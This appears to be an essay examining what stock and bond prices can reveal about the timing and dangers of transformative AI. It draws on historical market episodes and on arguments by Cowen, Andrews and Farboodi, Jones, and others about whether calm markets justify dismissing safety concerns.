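The Nasdaq share index, which contains many technology companies, quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell about 75 percent, back to its 1996 level, by October 2002. Internet use kept growing despite the crash. The number of web servers rose from about 23,000 in mid-1995 to 30 million in mid-2001 and 65 million in mid-2005. Both sets of figures come from *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009).

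Productivity growth in US business also rose after the crash, from about 1 percent a year in 2002 to 2.5 percent in 2004 and 2005. Shareholders in 2000 had been right about the internet's importance but too optimistic about how soon it would produce profits. Telecommunications companies had made the same error on a huge scale, and some of the optical fiber they laid in the 1990s was still unused in 2009.

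Choosing the winners was just as difficult. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) cites Netscape and MySpace, which once led their markets and then lost them, while Google and Facebook learned to make large profits from advertising. Even an investor who perfectly foresaw in March 2000 how the internet would affect advertising could not have bought shares on a stock exchange in the companies that gained most. Google went public in 2004, the year Facebook was founded.

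### A boom and bust without irrational investors

Pástor and Veronesi built a model in which a successful technology produces a boom and bust even though investors make no mistakes. A few small companies try out the technology first. Nobody knows whether it will make the economy more productive, but everyone can watch the results. After eight years, the whole economy adopts it if the results have been good enough. The chance of adoption is only about 2 percent at first.

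While a new technology is small, its failure would barely affect anyone's total wealth, so investors demand little extra return for the risk. Uncertainty about growth then raises the companies' share prices, as it can for AI companies. Good results raise profit forecasts and push prices up further, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will come to depend on the technology. A disappointment would then make everyone poorer, so investors demand a higher return, which lowers prices. The better profit forecasts affect prices more at first, and the higher required return affects them more later.

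The model gives a formula for the size of this effect at the moment of the decision. Uncertainty multiplies the small companies' market value by

e^(½A²s²) if the economy rejects the technology, and

e^(½(1 − 2γ)A²s²) if the economy adopts it

Here s is the uncertainty about the yearly gain in productivity, A is roughly the number of years over which the gain builds up, and γ is risk aversion. In the paper's main example, A is about 18, s is about 3.5 percentage points and γ is 4, so the first factor is 1.22 and the second is 0.25. If a technology is right at the threshold for adoption, the pioneers' shares are therefore worth about 80 percent less if it is adopted than if it is rejected, although their expected profits are almost the same either way.

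Investors in the model cannot predict the crash. Across 50,000 simulations, they earned, on average, the return they had required. The boom and bust appear only when someone selects the rare simulations in which the economy adopted the technology. Historians make a similar selection when they study technologies that were adopted, such as railways or the internet.

Some of the evidence fits the model, which predicts that shares in the new technology will become more sensitive to the rest of the market as adoption approaches. In 1997, the Nasdaq typically moved 1 percent when other US shares moved 1 percent. By mid-2002, it typically moved 2 percent. Pástor and Veronesi found a similar rise in sensitivity for American railroad shares in the 1850s. Between June 1853 and October 1857, railroad shares fell by 58 percent and other shares by 34 percent.

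The railroad evidence is weaker, because the price records are patchy and a banking panic struck in 1857. Pástor and Veronesi also infer the date of adoption partly from the share prices that their model is supposed to explain. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, looked for the same mechanism in the British railway boom and found little evidence of it. The model also can't explain why companies built surplus railways or laid unused fiber, since it includes almost no investment in the new technology. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrational investors may have contributed to the booms.

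Still, the model shows that "AI is a bubble" can mean two things. Campbell distinguishes a large rise and fall in prices from a price above what the asset is worth. Only the first can be observed directly. A crash in AI shares would meet the first definition, but it would not by itself show that investors had been foolish or that AI had failed. In the model, a crash is part of a new technology's success, and people can be better off after it because the economy becomes more productive even as share prices fall.

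Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* applies the model to AI and predicts that AI shares will become cheaper relative to earnings as AI's importance becomes clearer. Nvidia's shares had become cheaper in this sense by October 2026, but the same would have happened if investors had doubted that its profits would last. A better test is whether AI shares become more sensitive to the rest of the market, and whether other companies' shares become more volatile as those companies come to rely on AI.

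### The hydrogen bomb's secret fuel

In the best-known success of market forecasting, an economist used share prices to identify the secret fuel in the hydrogen bomb. Armen Alchian, who worked at the research organization RAND in the 1950s, wanted to know what the fuel was, but his colleagues wouldn't tell him. He looked up which companies produced the likely materials, including lithium, beryllium and thorium, and followed their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's share price had soared. Alchian circulated a paper naming lithium, and RAND's management made him withdraw it within days.

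No copy of the study survives, so Newhard (2014) reconstructed it in *The stock market speaks*. The United States first tested a lithium-fueled bomb on March 1, 1954, in the Castle Bravo test. Within three weeks, Lithium Corporation's shares had risen 48 percent. They ended the month up 28 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the Dow Jones index, and gained 461 percent over the year. *Explosive returns* (Struby, 2024) confirmed the result with stricter tests, but found that it depended somewhat on the period chosen to represent the shares' normal behavior.

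Alchian's memory of the timing doesn't match these prices. He recalled that the shares rose from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test, and then leveled off. Newhard found little movement during 1953, a rise in the two months before the test and a much longer rise after it. The shares did point to lithium, but they may have predicted the test less clearly than Alchian remembered.

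Traders had some public clues, such as a 1952 article in Popular Science speculating that lithium might go into hydrogen bombs. The government had secretly decided in 1951 to produce lithium for possible use in the bomb, and Newhard thinks the early rise in the company's shares suggests that insiders were trading. Anyone who guessed correctly could gain by buying the shares, because the company was small and a large government order would transform its profits. Such an order would barely have moved the shares of a company as large as DuPont.

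These were almost ideal conditions for a market forecast. The question had only a few possible answers, some people already knew the right one, and the winning company could expect more business within months.

### Two wars that investors had to imagine

The First World War is the standard example of markets failing to foresee a disaster. Ferguson (2008) concludes in *Earning from History?* that the war surprised investors. According to History News Network's report of his views, share prices had been calm, and the financial press didn't consider the possibility of war until July 22, 1914. That was more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and only days before the first declaration of war.

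Investors knew that a great war would lower the value of bonds. Ferguson (2005), in *Political Risk and the International Bond Market*, quotes The Economist's explanation that governments would have to borrow heavily, which would raise interest rates and so reduce the value of existing bonds. A trader who expected war could have profited by short selling government bonds in June and buying them back in late July. Waiting longer was risky, because so many investors rushed to sell that stock exchanges around the world closed in early August. London's stayed shut until the end of the year.

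Ferguson (2006), in *Political risk and the international bond market*, found that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Investors may have stopped reacting to crises because they had seen many end without a great war. But the outbreak of war doesn't prove that they had mispriced the risk. If war really was improbable until late July 1914, a small reaction in June was reasonable. Bond prices from a single crisis can't show whether investors should have seen a 5 percent chance of war or a 50 percent chance.

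The market's reaction to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is even harder to interpret. US share prices fell by a few percent after President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, but recovered within days. Investors knew about the missiles and the naval blockade but not about the secret messages between the two governments. Their calm looks wise in hindsight because no nuclear war followed.

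Yet prices might have fallen only slightly even if investors had thought an all-out nuclear war quite likely, since a bet on extinction is hard to collect. Buying after the fall made sense because it would make money if the crisis passed, and the loss might hardly matter if it didn't. Investors who feared a limited war had more reason to sell, because survivors would have needed safe savings. The small fall is therefore better evidence against widespread fear of a limited war than against fear of the end of civilization.

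### The slow reaction to COVID-19

Investors reacted late to COVID-19 in early 2020, even though they had plenty of public information and an easy way to profit from it. China locked down Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people, on January 23, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. The S&P 500 closed at a record high on February 19, then fell 34 percent by March 23.

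A trader who took the warnings seriously could have bought put options in early February, when they were cheap because few investors expected large price swings. Such puts can return many times their cost, so the trader didn't need to be certain of a crash.

Investors had good reasons to be uncertain. Health authorities had contained SARS, a related disease, in 2003, and many experts hoped to do the same again. Governments' responses were also hard to predict, and the shutdowns did much of the economic damage. But this uncertainty doesn't easily explain a record high. The episode is strong evidence against assuming that professional investors have thought carefully about a danger just because it is widely discussed.

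The error lasted weeks, because it soon became clear from the spread of infections that the optimists were wrong. The S&P 500 was back at a record by August, so a pessimist who held puts too long could have been right about the pandemic and still lost money. Investors would take longer to correct their mistakes about a danger from AI that gave no visible warning.

### Was Nvidia's price wrong before the AI boom?

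At the end of 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, Nvidia was worth about $360 billion. With the same 10 percent return and 4 percent growth as in the earlier calculations, free cash flow of $21.6 billion the next year would have justified that price. Nvidia earned about $4.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, so investors already expected profits to grow several times over, but they greatly underestimated the growth. Nvidia earned about $30 billion in the following fiscal year and about $226 billion in the four quarters to October 2026. By late November 2026 it was worth $3.985 trillion, eleven times its value at the end of 2022.

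This gain doesn't prove that the earlier price was wrong. At a valuation of $360 billion, investors who wanted a return of 10 percent a year needed Nvidia to be worth $527 billion on average after four years. Suppose they saw a 10 percent chance that it would be worth $3.985 trillion and a 90 percent chance that it would be worth $143 billion. The average is then $527 billion, so $360 billion would have been a fair price even though the less likely outcome occurred.

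Someone who put the chance of success at 30 percent would have valued the company at about $885 billion. That estimate made Nvidia's success three times as likely as the market price implied, so the success is some evidence that the price was too low. But anyone who picks Nvidia in 2026 already knows that it succeeded. A fair test would start with a list of technology companies drawn up in 2022 and count the failures too. A similar list from March 2000 would have made investors look far too optimistic.

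### Forecasts that take decades to check

Much of a share's value comes from cash that investors will receive in the distant future. With a required return of 10 percent and growth of 4 percent, the fraction that comes from cash received after year n is (1.04/1.10)ⁿ. That is 57 percent after ten years, 33 percent after twenty and 19 percent after thirty. If investors can't value distant payments at all, they can't value shares properly, and anyone who trusts share prices seems committed to trusting long-term forecasts too.

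The fraction of a share's value that comes from the first ten years depends on how quickly owners get their money. If a company pays out 2 percent of its share price a year and investors require a 7 percent annual return, the fraction is about 17 percent. If share buybacks raise the payout to 5 percent, it is about 38 percent, so most of the value is still more than ten years away.

But investors can be good at comparing shares without being good at forecasting the distant future. Every quarter they learn whether a company has sold more than its rivals, and those who guessed correctly make money and can place larger bets. A mistake about economic growth in the 2050s affects most shares and long-term bonds together, and investors won't discover it from quarterly reports. Share prices are therefore probably better evidence of which chipmaker is ahead than of whether AI will transform the economy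 in thirty years.

A large error in the overall level of share prices can be almost impossible to detect. Suppose investors overpay for shares and so will earn 2 percentage points a year less than they should. Yearly returns have a standard deviation of about 16 points. An analyst would need (2 × 16/2)² = 256 years of returns for the shortfall to be twice its standard error. Traders who spot the error also face the limits to arbitrage, because they may have to wait decades for other investors to agree.

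### What AI developers keep private

AI developers know how well their unreleased models perform, including models stronger than any they sell, and whether those models behaved dangerously in tests. Investors don't have these details, but they know such models exist, so prices can reflect a guess about them. If the truth is more dramatic than the guess, prices will be wrong even if every trader uses public information perfectly.

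Some secrets leak through trading or business decisions, as the identity of the bomb's fuel may have. A developer that expects a new model to be very profitable will order more computing power, and its suppliers' shares may rise before the public learns why. Andrews and Farboodi suspected that such leaks occurred before AI releases.

Bad news about safety is less likely to leak in this way. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model may tell only a few employees and outside evaluators, and it has no reason to place a large order that traders would notice. If it delays the release, investors may assume the model was disappointing.

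## Have market prices been used to dismiss safety concerns, and does the argument hold?

Several writers have used market prices to argue against warnings about AI, though most of them claimed less than their critics suggest. They make four claims: that prices show transformative AI is far away, that the investments of people who warn about AI show they don't believe their own warnings, that calm prices show the danger is small, and that AI is a bubble and its dangers are hype. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest, because AI could be very dangerous even if it is far away or the people warning about it are insincere.

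### Prices as evidence that AI is far away

In their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. They called market efficiency only a "reasonable prior", and they didn't present a late arrival as a reason to neglect safety. They suggested borrowing money to spend on safety research.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), a more skeptical forecast, gave market prices a smaller role. It defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten necessary steps, such as inventing the algorithms, running them for less than $25 an hour, building enough chips and power plants, and avoiding a major war. They estimated the probability of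 each step, assuming the others had succeeded, without taking any of the ten numbers from a market price, and multiplied them to get 0.4 percent.

Market prices appear only in the essay's last appendix. In May 2023 the one-year real interest rate was 1.2 percent, the 30-year rate was 1.6 percent, and shares in chip and software companies looked normally priced. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "weak" rather than "strong" evidence against transformative AGI by 2043, because markets had predicted the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones so badly.

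Even this may overstate the one-year rate's value as evidence. They described it as "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". But in the simple formula, a one-year rate depends only on growth and danger over the coming year, so it could be low in 2023 even if everyone expected transformative AGI in 2040.

In the appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put more weight on well-informed private investors. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had $115 billion in cash and could easily have hired more AI researchers, but chose not to. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion. They calculated that if transformative AGI would be worth $100 trillion a year, and Anthropic had a 10 percent chance of capturing a tenth of that for ten years, the company should be worth $10 trillion before adjusting for the wait. They called such signals "decent evidence".

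If the ten yearly payments start in 2043 and investors require a 10 percent return, the adjustment reduces the $10 trillion to about $1 trillion. That is still about 250 times what investors were paying, but they may have thought that Anthropic had little chance of winning. Three years later, Anthropic agreed to terms for raising $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion, not counting the new money, according to *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, 2026). The appendix's reasoning would imply that informed investors had gone from ruling out transformative AGI to nearly assuming it. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had become a successful company. At a required return of 10 percent and growth of 4 percent, a $900 billion valuation requires free cash flow of only $54 billion next year.

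Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed with the organizers of the contest they entered that AGI is a potential threat to humanity's existence and "worth worrying about today". They concluded that the problem would not become pressing within twenty years, which left time for critical research. A reader who trusts their 0.4 percent estimate might still use it as an excuse to postpone that research, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't recommend doing so.

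### One word from Marginal Revolution

In 2025 a Marginal Revolution post answered the title question of a new paper by Andrews and Farboodi, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, with "No". The rest of the post was the paper's abstract. The answer was about investors' beliefs, and the post didn't mention whether AI is safe.

It also went further than the abstract, which left open the possibility that investors had lowered their estimated probability of extreme outcomes such as extinction. They could have done so only if they had previously considered such outcomes possible.

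In their own October 2025 essay, Andrews and Farboodi came closer to the blog's answer, writing that investors seemed "unconvinced that AI will generate sustained or widespread growth, or more extreme outcomes". By July 2026 they had changed their emphasis, concluding that investors, "in aggregate, do take seriously the possibility of transformative AI". This "yes" is also tentative, since it is based on only 30 release dates, but anyone who cites the paper for a flat "No" now contradicts its authors.

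### Tyler Cowen on doom and portfolios

Cowen comes closest to treating calm prices as a sign of safety. In a Bloomberg column from November 2023, just after OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, he wrote that "the risk of doom does not show up in market prices" (republished by Advisor Perspectives, 2023). He pointed out that the extra returns investors demanded for taking risks were not especially high, and that few seasoned traders were willing to bet on a collapse.

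This was one of several arguments and came near the end. He had already argued that AI would probably lower the total risk to civilization, because better science would help people deal with pandemics, asteroids and other dangers. He also worried that a hostile country might develop very powerful AI before the United States did, complained that the case for doom lacked a large body of peer-reviewed research, and thought that nobody was going to stop AI anyway. He opposed slowing AI down, but ended the column by praising pessimists who work on making AI safer, a project that "we should continue to encourage".

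Cowen has become harsher about the sincerity of AI pessimists. His 2023 column noted that they almost never adjust their investments to fit their beliefs, but explained this kindly, saying they were "too sensible" to rethink every decision in life from scratch. In August 2026, after recommending put options to people who fear AI, he wrote on Marginal Revolution, "It is your shorts, whether explicit or implicit, that reveal your true soul." He added that the worriers perhaps hadn't bought puts because they sensed deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

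In a second post that month, on Marginal Revolution, Cowen offered a psychological explanation, though he said he generally dislikes them. He imagined a worrier who finds $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs too mundane to care about and clings to a more dramatic fear, partly because it is "the social glue that bonds my in-group together". These posts do accuse worried people of not fully believing what they say, though the accusation is hedged with "perhaps" and "how about".

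An expert's portfolio is evidence of how worried the expert is, which might matter to someone whose only reason to fear AI is that the expert seems frightened. It can't show whether the expert's arguments are correct, just as a doctor's smoking doesn't show that smoking is harmless. It is also weak evidence of the expert's worry, because the puts Cowen recommends would benefit most buyers only slightly. Someone who campaigned against nuclear weapons in 1983 while paying into a pension wasn't necessarily a hypocrite, since a 5 percent chance of nuclear war would have justified campaigning and still left a 95 percent chance of growing old and needing the savings.

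### Bubbles and sales pitches

Few named writers seem to argue directly that overpriced shares in AI companies show AI can't be dangerous. The more common charge in 2026 was that AI companies talk about extinction to attract money. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are implying that their own work is supremely important and "demands unprecedented investment". It adds that the fantasy of extinction distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, also sees the warnings as advertising for the technology's power.

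Prediction Market Prof (*There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, 2026) also dismisses the warnings but guesses that technology companies are about to cut their capital spending. Jacobin links the same kind of warning to a demand for more investment. If the same kind of warning can be used as evidence of both motives, it is poor evidence of either.

People who reject extinction scenarios don't necessarily reject other safety concerns. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls the scenarios "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" but says AI already causes harm and carries many real risks. He thinks the focus on extinction has made matters worse.

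Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the claim that companies issue warnings to raise their share prices by pointing out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. He adds that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the fear. A company could still sincerely believe a warning and also find it useful for raising money.

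The one clear market reaction to the warnings came in September 2026, when AI executives called for slower development and shares in suppliers of AI infrastructure fell. That doesn't suggest that warnings raise share prices. But it isn't a clean test of the theory that the warnings are a sales pitch, because investors were reacting to a possible slowdown, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares. Even if the warnings were meant to help sales, they could still be true, and the companies' profits wouldn't show how dangerous AI is.

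Whether a bubble should reassure anyone depends on why the shares are overpriced. If buyers have overestimated what AI can do, the dangers of very capable AI are probably further away. Yglesias makes this point from an investor's perspective, arguing that the opposite of the worriers' view is "it's all a bubble", because worriers and optimists both expect AI to become extremely powerful. A crash that happened because AI had stopped improving would therefore be evidence against the worriers.

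But shares can also be too expensive because competition will pass most of the gains to customers. AI would then be as capable as investors hoped, and perhaps harder to control, because many companies would be selling it cheaply. Caballero describes another possibility, in which optimistic valuations permanently expand the economy's capacity even though the valuations later fall. A data center built during a bubble can still be used to train models after its first owners have lost their money. Cowen himself treats share prices and technical progress as separate questions. In The Free Press in August 2026, he didn't dismiss the possibility of an AI bubble but saw "a clear path for further progress" in the technology.

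### What the critics object to

Critics mostly complain that the market argument misrepresents what worried people believe. Yglesias writes that AI optimists insist on calling everyone with safety concerns a "doomer", and then wonder why these people "aren't behaving like people who believe the world is doomed". According to the Model Thinking essay that Climateer Investing reposted, Cowen implies that the worriers' failure to short the market "makes light of the x-risk view" (existential risk). In an online discussion about betting on AI, one participant called demands that worried people bet "an unbelievably stupid form of rhetoric". Another thought this was harsh and that the people making the demands were misguided at worst. The reply was that the demands were, at worst, a "morale-degrading confusion tactic" aimed at people who work on the problem.

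The complaint is partly right. Cowen has used market prices to argue that doom is unlikely, as part of his case against slowing AI down. He has also used worried people's portfolios to question whether they mean what they say. But Chow and colleagues and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used prices to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, and all of them, including Cowen, spoke well of safety research. People who call the argument a deliberate tactic make the same mistake as people who say AI companies spread fear to sell their products. Both infer a motive from an argument they dislike.

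### The case for trusting prices

Investors have a financial reason to be careful that many public forecasters lack. Andrews and Farboodi describe investors as people with "skin in the game" who risk money on their convictions. A trader who is wrong about interest rates loses money and eventually has less to trade with. A columnist, a survey respondent or a writer of AI scenarios can usually be wrong for years without penalty, and a dramatic forecast may attract more attention than a dull one. The people who forecast AI most often are also those who already thought the subject important enough to study.

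Anyone who rejects the market's view should therefore be able to explain why so many people with money at stake are wrong. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen accuses worriers of giving themselves "a remarkable oracle-like epistemic status" and denying it to almost everyone else. This challenge is fair, and pointing out that markets are sometimes wrong doesn't answer it, because markets can be wrong in either direction and the worriers could be wrong too.

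Anyone who is sure of an economic boom before 2035 has to explain what traders have overlooked, which is hard because traders could make a great deal of money by foreseeing it. Most traders may not have looked closely, as in early 2020, when share prices reached a record while a pandemic was spreading. But that mistake lasted only weeks, and AI has been in the financial news for years.

The argument from market prices is strongest on the timing of an AI boom and weakest on extinction, the most important question for safety. Markets correct errors by rewarding people who are right, and nobody can collect a reward after extinction. Traders can therefore be well informed about next year's chip sales but have no financial reason to form an accurate opinion about whether AI will kill them.

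### How much can a calm market reduce the estimated danger?

The chance of a catastrophe from powerful AI is the chance that such AI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Market prices are informative mainly about the first. If someone puts the chance that such AI arrives within twenty years at 20 percent and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 10 percent, the overall chance is 2 percent.

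Suppose this person learns that bond markets are calm, and thinks calm is half as likely if powerful AI is coming as if it isn't. The odds that it is coming fall from 1:4 to 1:8, or 11 percent, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 2 to 1.1 percent. Someone with much more faith in markets might think calm is only a tenth as likely if powerful AI is coming, which would lower the overall chance to about 0.24 percent. In both cases, the chance of catastrophe if powerful AI does come stays at 10 percent, because a calm bond market is not evidence about whether developers can control their systems.

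A danger of this size can matter a great deal for policy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, notes that US policymakers value saving a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two decades, it could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

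The 5 percent figure depends on how well the spending works. If the spending removed only a fifth of the danger, it would be worth $20,000 per person, or about 1 percent of GDP a year for twenty years. Jones also built a formal model, and in most of the scenarios he considered, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year. One percent of US GDP is a little over $300 billion. His result gives no weight to the welfare of future generations, so it doesn't depend on a controversial view about how much they matter.

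By the same rough arithmetic, even the 0.24 percent estimate would justify spending a little over 1 percent of GDP a year, if the money could eliminate the danger. But a 1 percent chance of extinction over twenty years would add only about 0.05 percentage points to a twenty-year bond yield, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. So even if all investors believed the danger was large enough to justify the spending, nobody could detect that belief in bond prices.

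Jones uses the 1 percent figure as an example, and none of this proves that the danger is that high. He writes that many experts put the danger over the next decade or two at 0.3 percent or more, but they may be wrong. At a probability of 0.01 percent, removing the danger would be worth only $1,000 per person, or $50 a year. Money might also do little good if researchers don't know how to make powerful AI safe. These are serious objections to a large safety budget, but they require evidence about AI that a calm market can't provide.

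Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They ask what a benevolent planner acting for all humanity would do about transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk couldn't be eliminated.

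The planner accepts more danger if the benefit each person gets from extra wealth has no upper limit, because a good enough future can then outweigh a chance of no future. Even so, the planner would pay a lot for safety, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on it. That conclusion depends on both the risk and the planner's values, and share prices don't reflect those values or the welfare of people who own no shares.

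### What owners lose and what everyone else loses

A share price measures what a company is worth to its owners, so it can rise on news that is terrible for everyone. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and decides to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing immediate extinction. If everyone survives, the model will add $50 billion to the company's value. The company's expected value is then 0.99 × $1,050 billion, or about $1,040 billion, so its shares should rise by about 4 percent.

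The same release would impose an expected loss of $34 trillion on the 340 million people in the United States, at Jones's $100,000 per person. The shareholders might die too, but this doesn't lower the share price, because selling wouldn't make them safer. Someone else would buy the shares, and the company would release the model anyway. The price therefore reflects only the profit in the futures where people survive to collect it.

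*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* argues that markets are probably steering humanity toward a superintelligence that nobody can control, even though its author has a doctorate in economics from the University of Chicago, wrote a free-market textbook and credits markets with making ordinary people richer than medieval kings. The paper is aimed at people who already believe that such AI would seriously endanger human survival. For them, a high valuation is no comfort, because it gives developers more money to build the AI they fear.

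Disasters that leave survivors affect prices more. A developer whose model caused $5 trillion in damage could face lawsuits, new laws and angry customers, and investors who expected this would pay less for its shares. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the company was worth $500 billion, other people would bear at least $4.5 trillion of the damage. Some of those losses would fall on other listed companies, so a calm market across many industries is some evidence that investors don't expect such a disaster soon. It is weaker evidence about harm to people who own few shares, or about a loss of political freedom that left profits intact.

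### Calm that depends on concern

Investors estimate the danger that will remain after other people have tried to prevent it. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards and a 1 percent chance with them, and investors are 95 percent sure that governments and developers will adopt the safeguards. They then expect a danger of

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%

If a minister takes calm markets as proof that there is no problem and cancels the safeguards, the danger rises to 10 percent. The investors made no mistake, but they had assumed that ministers would take the problem seriously.

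Similarly, an airline's share price may be high partly because investors expect mechanics to inspect the planes, so a high price isn't a good reason to fire the mechanics. To estimate the value of safeguards from share prices, an analyst would have to study how prices change when safeguards become more or less likely. Even then, the estimate would cover only their value to shareholders. If shares rise when a government drops a safety rule, the rule may have been useless, or it may have protected other people at shareholders' expense.

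Nobody knows how much the current calm in market prices depends on investors expecting safeguards. Investors who think AI is harmless would pay the same prices as investors who think it is dangerous but expect others to manage the danger. Anyone who cites calm prices as evidence against a safety policy must therefore first find out whether investors were counting on that policy. This argument doesn't show that there is a large risk hidden behind the calm prices.

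### High valuations as proof of danger

People who fear AI sometimes use prices just as carelessly. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* lists a common reply from worriers who are told to bet on their beliefs: "We bought Nvidia. We got rich. So there!" They deserve some credit for recognizing earlier than most investors that AI would become powerful and valuable. But optimists expected that too, so the profits don't support the worriers' further claim that AI is dangerous.

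In the earlier example, powerful AI had a 20 percent chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10 percent chance of being catastrophic if it did. Suppose high prices for AI shares are twice as likely if powerful AI is coming in that time as if it isn't. Those prices then raise the chance of its arrival to 33 percent, and the overall chance of catastrophe from 2 to 3.3 percent. That increase is worth noticing, but the 10 percent figure is still an assumption. High valuations may even be slight evidence that the true figure is lower, since shares are worth more to investors who expect their companies and customers to survive.

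Anyone who thinks profits prove a view right must also accept that losses prove it wrong. Cowen reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bets on AI, lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026. Few people who fear AI would have concluded from that loss that they were safer, and it gave them no good reason to.
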